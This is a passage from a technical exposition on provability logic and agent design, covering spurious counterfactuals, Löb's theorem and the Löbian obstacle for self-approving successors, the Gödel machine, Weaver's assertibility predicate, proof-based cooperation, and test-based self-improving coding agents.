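At level 0, □(A = 1 → U = 10) and □(A = 2 → U = 10) are both true, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. This makes A = 1 → U = 10 false at level 0, so □(A = 1 → U = 10) is false at every higher level. The formula A = 2 → U = 10 is true at every level, including level 0, where the agent does not take action 2. From level 1 on, the agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 10. It does not need the rule about taking actions that the theory rules out, because it checks the best outcome first.

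An ordinary computer can fill in such a table for any agent and world that these formulas can describe. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives similar results for some agents without an oracle.

### Choices that depend on nonstandard models

If PA is consistent, level 0 describes nothing real. But PA proves only what is true in all its models, including the nonstandard ones in which a search for a contradiction in PA succeeds. Critics of the 2011 rule objected that an agent's choice will therefore always depend on what the agent does in models where PA is inconsistent.

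Suppose two agents that follow the 2011 rule play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their programs are identical except that the first checks "I do not cooperate" first and the second checks "I do not defect" first. In reality, neither check succeeds. But in a model where PA is inconsistent, every sentence has a proof, so each agent takes the action it checks first. The first cooperates and the second defects. The sentence "if the first agent cooperates, so does the second" is false in this model, so PA does not prove it. A trivial difference between the programs therefore prevents the first agent from proving that cooperating gives it 2, which would be its reason to cooperate.

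*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a single agent with the same difficulty. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5 because PA cannot prove that action 1 pays 10, though anyone who trusts PA would say that it does. Suppose PA proved A = 1 → U = 10. Then PA could also prove that this proof exists, that the agent therefore takes action 1, and that U = 10. Since action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, PA would have proved its own consistency, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

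PA does prove A = 1 → U = 0. The proof is that the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, that PA would then be inconsistent, and that action 1 would give U = 0. The implication is a valid statement about what happens if A = 1, but it seems to be the wrong answer to what the agent would get by taking action 1. The post argues that we should trust our intuitions here, though one could object that they are worthless in such a strange case.

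### What an untaken action would have led to

The remedies make the agent choose well in many cases, but they don't explain what makes a consequence statement spurious. A consequence statement about an action the agent doesn't take is what philosophers call a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened. Its condition is logically impossible as well as false, because a deterministic program can return only the number it does return.

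A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested two tests for telling spurious statements from genuine ones. Under the first, a statement is spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its premise or to prove its conclusion directly. The reply was that proof lengths depend on details of the formal system, and one could choose a system in which the correct proofs are the long ones. Under the second, a statement is genuine if it has a proof that does not use the agent's code. This works for Newcomb's problem as Slepnev wrote it, but not when the predictor runs `agent2()`, because a proof that the prediction matches the choice then has to use the code of both programs.

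The gap becomes clear when someone uses the algorithm to judge another agent. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always plays Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. PA easily proves that the program does not play Medium, so it also proves "if the program plays Medium, it gets 3", and the algorithm may name Medium as the program's best policy. The algorithm is reliable about itself only because its choice depends on the proofs it finds. Soares and Fallenstein also ask whether such a program is any more an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it.

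Benson-Tilsen (2014) analyses the problem formally for agents that know too much about themselves. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed reasoning about such impossible conditions as an open problem.

Correct consequence statements can also lead to a disappointing result. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows that the agent can predict people, so she writes 9. The agent works out that she will write 9 and proves that writing 1 gives it $1 and that any higher number gives it nothing. So it writes 1, and the person gets $9.

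## Whether an agent can trust its own proofs

Suppose a machine is allowed to start a pump only after it has proved, in a theory T, the sentence φ, "the pump's control program never raises the pressure above the limit". It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. The machine knows exactly how the assistant works, so it can prove in T that φ has a proof in T. However, it still has to prove φ before it may start the pump.

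In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) uses a machine of this kind to show what an agent loses when it cannot rely on its own theory. To infer φ from "φ has a proof", the machine would need the theorem Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ. This implication is true if T is sound, but T does not in general prove it. The machine therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already established that φ has a proof.

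Sometimes it cannot even do that, because a short argument may show that φ has a proof when the proof itself is too long for any computer to write out. The machine then knows that it could in principle prove φ, but it still may not start the pump.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 exactly when a theory can make this step. With □φ as short for Prov(⌜φ⌝), his proof uses three facts about provability, the *derivability conditions*, which hold for PA, ZFC and similar theories:

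- C1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- C2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- C3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

C1 holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T can prove the results of such calculations. C2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can be joined, and adding ψ by modus ponens makes a proof of ψ. C3 is the general statement of C1, proved inside T by induction.

*Löb's theorem* states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then φ", constructed by the same diagonalization as in Tarski's theorem.

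| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | the construction of ψ |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | from 1, by C1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | from 2, by C2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | from 3, by C2 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | C3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | from 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | from 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □ψ | from 9, by C1 |
| 11 | φ | from 8 and 10 |

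T therefore proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ, which makes the implication unnecessary. If φ is the sentence 0 = S0, the implication is equivalent to Con(T), so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of this result. The logician Raymond Smullyan called reasoners with this limitation "modest". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains that they are confident in particular beliefs they have proved, but have no general confidence in their own beliefs.

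Löb's theorem gives no reason to doubt any proof. If T is sound and proves □φ, then φ has a proof in T. But some theories would become inconsistent if they allowed the inference from □φ to φ. The consistent theory PA + ¬Con(PA), for example, proves that it proves 0 = 1, so an agent that used this theory and made that inference would conclude that 0 = 1.

### Changing the permission instead of the theory

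One easy repair is to let the machine start the pump when it has proved either φ or □φ. This changes the action rule but not the theory, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out. The repair is safe if T is sound, and it handles both the case of the assistant and the case of the proof that is too long to write. Weaver gives two cases in which it is not enough.

In one case, the machine proves φ ∨ □φ. The pump is safe whichever half is true, but the machine may have no proof of either half. Adding □□φ, □□□φ and so on to the permitted sentences doesn't help.

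In the other, the machine needs a general statement ∀n φ(n), and it has proved ∀n □φ(n), which means that every case has a proof. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T". T proves ∀n □φ(n) by a short argument that Weaver credits to the logician Solomon Feferman. If n does not code such a proof, T can confirm this by calculation. If n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). But ∀n φ(n) is Con(T), which a consistent T does not prove.

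The designer cannot safely tell the machine to ignore every □ when it decides whether a theorem permits an action. PA proves □Con(PA) → □(0 = S0), which means that if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. Without the boxes, this becomes Con(PA) → 0 = S0, which is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent".

### Approving a successor

The difficulty is greater when the assistant may act as well as think. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) considers agents that take an action only after proving that it achieves their goal. One available action is to build a successor, another agent that follows the same rule with the same theory T. An agent that rewrites its own program also builds a successor, which is the later version of itself.

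Before building the successor, the parent has to prove this:

For every action b, if the successor does b, then b achieves the goal.

From the successor's program it can prove only this:

For every action b, if the successor does b, then T proves that b achieves the goal.

To conclude that an action b achieves the goal from the fact that T proves it does, the agent would need T to prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ of the form "b achieves the goal". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action achieves the goal. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor as good as itself this way. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. Agents that do approve similar successors are called *tiling* agents, because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

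The parent could avoid the obstacle by working out and checking each of the successor's actions in advance, but then it would gain little from having a successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, restate Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that a parent should be able to approve a successor whose actions it cannot predict, and call it the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a technical report on it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place (abstract in MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

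A toy version of the problem shows how an apparently sensible rule for approving successors can fail. In the post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a program X answers two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it accepts the chocolate, every successor it accepts does too, every successor that *they* accept does too, and so on. X can find out whether PA proves any given sentence. Suppose X always takes the chocolate, and consider five rules for accepting Y:

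| X accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|
| (never) | X wins but has no successor |
| Y has the same code as X | X wins but rejects a copy with one trivial change |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | X wins but rejects itself |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, so is Y" | X accepts every program, and loses |
| PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | X wins and accepts itself |

X, the program with the third rule, rejects itself because PA proves "if X is a winner, PA is consistent". An inconsistent PA would prove that every program is a winner, including one that refuses chocolate, and X would accept that program. So if PA proved that X is a winner, PA would also prove its own consistency.

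The fourth rule makes X accept every program Y, even one that refuses chocolate, though it seems to require that Y be no worse than X. Let Y be any program, and let σ be the sentence "if X is a winner, so is Y". If PA proves σ, then X accepts Y. Since a winner accepts only winners, Y is a winner if X is, so σ is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □σ → σ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves σ, and X therefore accepts Y.

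Under the last rule, a program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X accepts itself, because "X cannot lose in fewer steps than X" is a law of logic. If PA is sound, then since X cannot lose in one step, none of its successors can. It follows that X cannot lose in two steps, so none of its successors can either, and the same holds for every number of steps. The argument which showed that the fourth rule fails does not work here, because if X accepts Y and X cannot lose in n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose in n steps, one step short of what the rule requires.

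The designer, assuming that PA is sound, can prove that this X is a winner, but X cannot prove it in PA. X knows only that its successors are no worse than it is, so it could pass on any fault it had.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that rewrites its own program whenever it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. Its initial program has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment in the meantime. The other searches for proofs from six groups of axioms:

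- hardware: how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- rewards: what each instruction and action costs, and which inputs count as reward
- environment: what the designer assumes about how the world responds
- mathematics: arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings
- initial state: the contents of memory at the start, including the program itself
- utility: what the machine is to maximise, for instance the expected sum of future rewards

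The proof searcher produces a candidate rewrite together with a proof. It looks for a proof of a *target theorem*, which compares two versions of the machine's memory at some time t₁ in the near future. They differ in a single bit, the switch:

utility if the switch is 1 > utility if the switch is 0

If the switch is 1, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. If it is 0, the machine keeps its present program and continues searching. The target theorem therefore compares the rewrite with everything the machine might find later. If waiting would probably lead to a better rewrite, the theorem is false, and the machine should not find a proof of it.

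The two sides of the comparison describe states in which someone has set the bit to 1 or to 0. Neither side is an implication with a false premise, so the spurious proofs that affected agents with consequence statements do not arise in the same way. In this respect the Gödel machine resembles Green's robot, whose theory could apply an action to any state.

The machine needs to know only which utility is larger, not the value of either. A rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes negligible time to install is worth making whatever happens to the machine later. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial problem solver spends a very long time setting itself up in a world that gives a reward for each press of a lever. There is a short proof that interrupting the set-up to press the lever is better.

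Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal in this sense, assuming the axioms are consistent. But the theorem needs a stronger assumption, that the axioms are sound, at least in what they imply about utility. With PA + ¬Con(PA) among its axioms, the machine could prove that it should rewrite itself to stake everything on the earlier bet that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed, even though that bet never pays.

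Löb's theorem affects only some rewrites. To justify a faster subroutine, the machine has to prove that the old and new code give the same outputs, which requires no belief in its own soundness. Replacing the proof searcher is harder to justify, because the value of the old or new searcher depends on the rewrites it will later find, each of which will come with a proof that it is useful. The direct way to count these future rewrites as improvements is to use the principle that if a target theorem has a proof, it is true, or □φ → φ for sentences φ that the machine has not yet proved. Without this principle, the machine has to compare the searchers in some other way, for example by showing that one finds all the same proofs sooner.

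Schmidhuber notes correctly that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects, but the machine still has to find that proof. He also accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, and remarks that people couldn't do much about those either. But people do sometimes act without such a proof. For example, anyone who trusts PA will act on Con(PA), even though PA cannot prove it if PA is consistent.

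The search is also slow. It runs every possible proof-writing program, giving each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If a program 50 bits long would find the proof in a million steps, the search may take about 10²¹ steps. It is still called "optimal" in the technical sense, because the slowdown, here a factor of about 10¹⁵, does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

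Hibbard objects that axioms about the environment must include assumptions about how probable different environments are, and that these assumptions are somewhat arbitrary. A proof about the environment is then no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions.

### Adding consistency as an axiom

The most direct way to deal with Löb's theorem is to give the parent a stronger theory than the successor. Let T₀ be PA, and form each Tₙ₊₁ by adding the axiom Con(Tₙ) to Tₙ. A parent using T₁ can then trust a successor's proofs in T₀ about the pump. These proofs conclude that something never happens. Such a conclusion is true if T₀ is consistent, and T₁ has Con(T₀) as an axiom.

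T₁ needs an axiom stronger than the consistency of T₀ to cover claims that something eventually happens, such as "this program halts". The stronger axioms are □φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □ means provability in T₀, and logicians call them a *reflection principle*. An agent reasoning in T₁ can then accept anything T₀ proves, but it still can't do the same for proofs in T₁.

An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, and so on for a hundred generations. Each generation can prove less than the one before, and the last cannot approve any successor.

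Alan Turing in 1939 and Feferman in 1962 studied sequences of theories that continue through the infinite ordinals. T_ω combines all the theories Tₙ, T_ω₊₁ adds the statement that T_ω is consistent, and so on. Starting at a later stage still does not let the generations continue forever, because each successor needs a theory from an earlier stage and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. The proof of Goodstein's theorem uses the same fact about ordinals.

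Turing also found that every true claim of the "never" kind has a proof in some theory at stage ω + 1. Feferman extended this to all true sentences of arithmetic, using a stronger reflection principle and later stages. These results depend on how one describes the theories, so they don't provide a way around incompleteness. Turing describes T_ω by a program that lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, but does something else if it finds a counterexample to the claim. To know that this program gives the ordinary list, one already has to know that the claim is true.

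### Successors that never run out

A ZFC agent can approve a PA agent, since ZFC proves that all theorems of PA are true. But here too, the approved agent uses a weaker theory than the agent approving it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for agents to keep approving successors forever without their theories falling below a fixed level of strength.

In one construction, each agent's theory Tₙ includes PA and accepts the theorems of the next theory Tₙ₊₁, provided that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each agent can confirm this condition for its own n by calculation. Without the condition, T₀ could turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by adding 1 to every index. It would then accept its own theorems and so, by Löb's theorem, be inconsistent. With the condition, the same argument would require T₀ to prove that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC,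 which it cannot do.

This works, but it has a strange consequence. T₀ can prove that if the condition held for every n, T₀ would be inconsistent in just this way. It turns out to prove that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that ZFC is inconsistent.

The other construction adds a constant κ, a number that the theory's axioms barely constrain. If the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, and κ is greater than 0, the parent may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The axioms hold for every ordinary value of κ, so the designer can regard κ as arbitrarily large, but the agent cannot, because its theory does not prove that κ is greater than 0. It is also unclear what κ would mean to the agent. Weaver calls both constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable.

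### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's own proposal adds a new predicate to the language, written here as Assert(φ), for "there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ". Its axioms include these:

- φ → Assert(φ)
- Assert(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ Assert(φ) ∨ Assert(ψ)
- Assert(∀n φ(n)) ↔ ∀n Assert(φ(n))
- Assert(φ → ψ) → (Assert(φ) → Assert(ψ))

Weaver leaves out the axiom Assert(φ) → φ. Adopting it, he argues, would mean declaring all justifications valid at once, including those that use the axiom itself, which would be circular. He also drops the law "φ or not φ" for sentences that contain the new predicate. A sentence that states its own unassertibility would cause trouble if the theory had either the axiom or this law, but without them the theory only proves that the sentence is false.

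A further axiom states that all the axioms listed so far are assertible. The theory can then prove that all its theorems are assertible. The axioms are assertible, and modus ponens leads from assertible sentences to assertible ones, so by induction every line of every proof is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the conclusion is Assert(φ), not φ.

The machine now gets a new rule that Assert(φ) permits any action φ permits. This settles every case Weaver raised. If the machine proves φ, then φ is assertible. If it proves φ ∨ □φ, it can infer Assert(φ) ∨ Assert(φ), which is just Assert(φ). If it proves ∀n □φ(n), it can infer ∀n Assert(φ(n)) and then Assert(∀n φ(n)).

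The proposal works for these cases, but the agent's proof about itself is weaker than it looks, because the axioms allow every sentence to be assertible, including 0 = 1. Weaver uses the interpretation in which every sentence is assertible to show that the extended theory is consistent if the original one is. The real assurance comes from the designer's proof, from outside the theory, that if the original theory is sound, the extended one never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency of the original theory isn't enough, because if the designer starts from PA + ¬Con(PA), the extended theory proves Assert(0 = 1), and the new rule would let the machine do anything that a proof of 0 = 1 permits.

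Successors that act remain difficult, because each handover adds one more "it is assertible that" to what the parent can prove about the goal. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act, which turns it back into an assistant. For successors that must act, he introduces infinitely many constants with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent may act on a proof that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over, the second on a proof with κ₂, and so on, so each agent's constant allows for the step added by the next handover. No ordinary natural numbers can satisfy all these equations, since they would have to decrease forever. But any finite number of the equations can hold together, so by compactness there is a model in which they all do, with nonstandard numbers for the constants.

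*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead weakens the notion of belief. Its agents do not believe contradictions, but they do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem is not derivable in the resulting logic. The paper presents this as realistic for human-like agents with imperfect information. This approach is less useful to an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA, because provability in PA satisfies C1 to C3 and the designer cannot change that.

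### Theories that assert their own consistency

The logician Dan Willard avoided Gödel's second theorem by making arithmetic weaker. From the 1990s on, he constructed consistent theories, each with an axiom stating that the whole theory, including that axiom, proves no contradiction. These theories use operations such as subtraction and division, which never produce larger numbers, and they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. The usual proof of C3 needs codes of proofs about proofs. These codes are far larger than those of the original proofs, and Willard's theories cannot prove that numbers that large exist.

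An agent with such a theory could still prove many useful facts, including versions of PA's theorems about what never happens. But it could not prove that an ordinary multiplication program halts on every input. It would also assume its own consistency as an axiom. Anyone can add such an axiom, even to an inconsistent theory, so Willard had to prove separately that his theories are consistent.

### Trusting proofs up to a certain length

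A real successor searches only for proofs up to some limit, say n symbols. For any particular sentence φ, T proves "if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ". If such a proof exists, T proves φ. If none exists, T proves that too, since there are only finitely many strings of at most n symbols to check. The parent can therefore approve a limited successor with a finite list of actions without adding axioms to T.

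Checking every string would take far too long. Pudlák's proofs of consistency up to n symbols, mentioned earlier in connection with finite theories, are much shorter, and they are enough for sentences like the one about the pump. But their length still grows with n, so the parent usually has to read longer proofs than its successor. Suppose the parent needs a proof of n² symbols to approve a successor with limit n. A parent that can search proofs of up to 10¹² symbols can approve a successor with a limit of a million, which can approve one with a limit of a thousand. Successive agents still get weaker, though this may be acceptable to a designer who wants only a few generations.

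### Artemov's form of the consistency statement

Sergei Artemov has argued that PA does prove its own consistency if we state it properly. Con(PA) is a single sentence with the quantifier "for every number", which in nonstandard models also covers numbers that code no real proof. Artemov instead takes consistency to be a series of statements of the form "proof D does not end in a contradiction", one for each actual proof D. He counts the series as proved if there is a method that produces a PA proof of each statement, and PA proves that the method always works.

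Such a method exists. It takes the finitely many axioms used in a given proof and shows that they are consistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) mentions that ZFC likewise proves that every finite set of its axioms can be proved consistent in ZFC. Artemov concludes that Gödel's second theorem does not rule out a proof of PA's consistency by PA's own means.

This has some force as a point about what mathematicians meant by consistency, but it changes little for the agent. The series is another case of Weaver's ∀n □φ(n), from which the agent still cannot infer ∀n φ(n). Feferman's short argument also gives a method of this kind for PA + ¬Con(PA), a theory that proves its own inconsistency, so an agent would learn very little about a theory from the existence of such a method. The agent could already check whether any particular proof ends in a contradiction by looking at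 its last line.

### What accepting a theory commits one to

People who accept PA rarely doubt Con(PA), and Feferman thought they were right not to. On his view, accepting a theory commits a person to further statements, such as that the theory is consistent and that its theorems are true. Philosophers call this the *implicit commitment thesis*. It would be odd to assert every theorem of PA and then add that some might be false.

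Walter Dean and others doubt that the thesis holds in general, because the reasons for accepting a theory may not extend to a claim about the whole theory. On William Tait's account of finitism, for example, a finitist accepts each theorem of primitive recursive arithmetic after working through its proof. To claim that all the theorems are true, the finitist would need a general concept of the functions that the theory describes, which finitists don't have on this account. Someone may also use a theory without believing it. For example, they can use ZFC to show that a program never halts while remaining neutral about infinite sets.

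Even if the thesis is true, it does not help an agent that can only prove theorems in T. The agent would need the commitment as a new axiom, and it would then be using a stronger theory with a new commitment of its own. Repeating this step leads back to the sequences of Turing and Feferman. Whoever builds the agent has to accept T as sound on grounds that the agent does not have.

### Cooperation by proof

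Löb's theorem can also give an agent something it wants. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mihály Bárász and colleagues describe a program that cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. When two such programs meet, each waits for a proof about the other, and one might expect both to wait in vain and defect. Let a be "the first program cooperates" and b be "the second program cooperates". Then PA proves a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, and:

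1. If "a and b" has a proof, then a has a proof and so does b.
2. If b has a proof, the first program cooperates. If a has a proof, the second one does.
3. So PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a ∧ b.

If their searches go far enough, both programs find the proof and cooperate. Their code can be different, as long as PA can prove how each of them decides. If PA is sound, nobody can exploit such a program, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate.

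A small change in the rule reverses the result. Suppose each program defects if it finds a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. Both programs then defect, even though this rule looks more generous, because the same four-line argument now applies to "both defect", so PA proves that both defect.

The original program also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues therefore describe a stricter program, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PA alone would not be enough for the second check when the opponent is the original program. Proving that the original program defects against one that always defects requires proving that PA does not prove the false sentence "the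 second program cooperates", which implies that PA is consistent.

*Payor's lemma* gives a simpler route to the same kind of cooperation: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Since x implies □x → x, C1 and C2 give that □x implies □(□x → x), which by the assumption implies x. PA therefore proves □x → x. By C1 it also proves □(□x → x), and so, by the assumption, it proves x. The argument uses neither C3 nor a self-referential sentence. If x is "both programs cooperate", and each program cooperates when it finds a proof of □x → x, then both will cooperate.

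### Probability and tests in place of proof

Abram Demski hopes to use Payor's lemma for cooperation, but he has lost interest in proof as a way for agents to approve their successors. In late 2024 he knew of nobody else from the original group who was still working on that problem. He, Hsia and Rapoport now study agents that maximise expected utility. Their paper starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong had not shown that such agents *would* approve their successors, and the paper sketches some first results on that question.

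One form of updateless decision theory has the agent choose a whole policy at once. If utility depends only on the agent's outward behavior, then every policy that includes self-modification can be matched by one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper describes this result as unsatisfying because everything happens in one calculation and the agent never has to rely on a later decision.

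In the other form of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, and its expectations about its own choices can lead it to a worse result. Suppose it presses a button twice and has forgotten the first press by the time it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red. To show that such an agent would leave its later decisions alone, the paper has to assume that the agent faces no problems of this kind. It also assumes that the agent's estimate of the value of its future choice is at least as high as the value of the best option. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and acknowledges that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle.

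*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers agents that estimate quantities using arguments that later arguments can overturn. Such an agent could raise its estimate after learning that a good argument for doing so exists, without seeing the argument. The agent could revise its estimate again if a better argument pointed the other way. The paper describes this kind of self-trust as plausible because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply.

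Meanwhile, researchers have built self-modifying software that doesn't rely on proofs. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) describes language models that routinely revise their own outputs, train on data they generated and rewrite the software around them. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, replaces Schmidhuber's target theorem with a test. It keeps an archive of coding agents, has one of them rewrite its own code, and runs the new version on a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into the archive as possible starting points for further changes. The share of tasks solved on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20 to 50 percent while the underlying language model stayed the same.

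A good score may be luck, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will sooner or later accept a bad one. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) explains how the Statistical Gödel Machine (Wu and colleagues, 2025) limits this risk. It tests each change with something like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds or worse, that the new version will do better than the old. If the change is no improvement, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5 percent, no matter how often the agent checks. The machine accepts a change when the money reaches a set amount, and it raises that amount for later changes to keep the chance of ever accepting a bad one below a fixed limit.

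*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* builds on this method. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, its additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of four or five tasks could be due to chance.

The statistical guarantees also have a gap, because they assume that the tasks and the evaluation do not depend on the agent. A self-modifying agent produces much of the data and many of the tests it uses to judge itself, and the paper leaves open whether the guarantees still hold in that case. Its system keeps the language model fixed and does not let the agent rewrite the procedure that accepts or rejects changes, so the agent never has to approve a new version of that procedure but also cannot improve it.

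## What an agent can do where it has no proof

Suppose an agent can keep 5 for certain (action 1) or take a bet that pays 10 unless the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7 (action 2). PA can prove whether the digit is a 7, because a program can calculate the digits of π and its finished run would give a proof. But no computer could complete that run, and nobody knows a shortcut. The agent proves A = 1 → U = 5 and finds no consequence statement for action 2, so it keeps the 5. Most people would take the bet, because about one digit in ten is a 7, which makes the bet worth about 9 on average.

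*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons someone might not know what a computer will output. They may not know the input, for example because it depends on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know the input and the program but not have had time to work out the result. They could work out the result just by thinking, but they would have to look at the coin to learn how it landed.

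Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. One of its laws is that if φ implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ. If the digit is not a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must also be certain that the digit is not a 7. To obey the law in every such case, the agent would have to be logically omniscient.

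### Premises about the world

No calculation can tell the robot whether the cable between the lever and the door is intact. Its theory needs a premise about this, and D3 is such a premise: if the robot is at the lever and pulls, the door opens. D3 is false if someone has cut the cable, if the lever has rusted or if the door is locked. The designer can add these exceptions:

∀s ((AtLever(s) ∧ ¬Cut(s) ∧ ¬Rusty(s) ∧ ¬Locked(s)) → Open(pull(s)))

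The robot now has to prove three more things before it can prove that its plan works, and the axiom is still false if there is a heavy chair against the door. No list of axioms covers everything that could stop an action from working, which McCarthy called the *qualification problem*. A longer list of exceptions makes the axiom false less often, but the robot then rarely finds a proof because it cannot check every condition.

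McCarthy's remedy was to let the program assume that nothing is unusual unless its axioms imply otherwise. The robot then expects the door to open, and gives up this conclusion if it learns that someone has cut the cable. In first-order logic, by contrast, adding an axiom never removes a theorem, because the old proof is still valid. The robot therefore acts on some conclusions that its axioms do not prove.

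A false premise can also make the theory inconsistent. Suppose an agent has two thermometers and records each reading as a fact about the temperature, T:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T = 20 | first thermometer |
| 2 | T = 21 | second thermometer |
| 3 | 20 = 21 | from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬(20 = 21) | arithmetic |
| 5 | A = 1 → U = 1000000 | from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A = 2 → U = 1000000 | from 3 and 4 |

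Because the readings differ by one degree, the agent can prove that either action is worth a million, or any other amount. If the designer gives the agent a list of possible utilities, it can prove that every action leads to the highest utility on the list.

The agent can more safely record "the first thermometer shows 20" and "the second thermometer shows 21", which are both true. But to conclude anything about the temperature, it needs a premise such as "a thermometer is accurate to within one degree unless it is broken", which raises the qualification problem again.

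The designer can instead give the premises probabilities. If the lever works with probability 0.9, an open door has utility 10 and the walk has utility −2, the expected utility of the robot's plan is 0.9 · 10 − 2 = 7. The agent can prove this in PA, but the proof establishes only the arithmetic. The designer still has to estimate the 0.9 from experience.

### Acting on an unfinished proof

A program can also estimate how probable a mathematical claim is while still trying to prove it. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) shows how to do this in propositional logic, which has sentence letters, "and", "or" and "not", but no "for all".

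Their prover checks whether a conclusion follows from some premises by looking for a counterexample. It writes the premises and the negation of the conclusion as a list of clauses, each made of alternatives joined by "or". A *path* picks one alternative from each clause. A path is closed if it contains both a letter and its negation, and otherwise it is open. An open path describes a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

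For example, let B be "the battery is charged" and L be "the lamp is on". The premises are "if the battery is charged, the lamp is on" and "the lamp is not on", and the conclusion is "the battery is not charged". The clauses are ¬B ∨ L, ¬L and B. There are two paths:

- ¬B, ¬L, B
- L, ¬L, B

Both are closed, so the conclusion follows.

With 20 clauses of three alternatives each, there are 3²⁰ paths, or about 3.5 billion. If the program finds a contradiction by the fifth clause, it can rule out all 3¹⁵ paths (about 14 million) that begin with the same five choices, without checking each one. It can therefore keep track of the fraction of paths it has covered.

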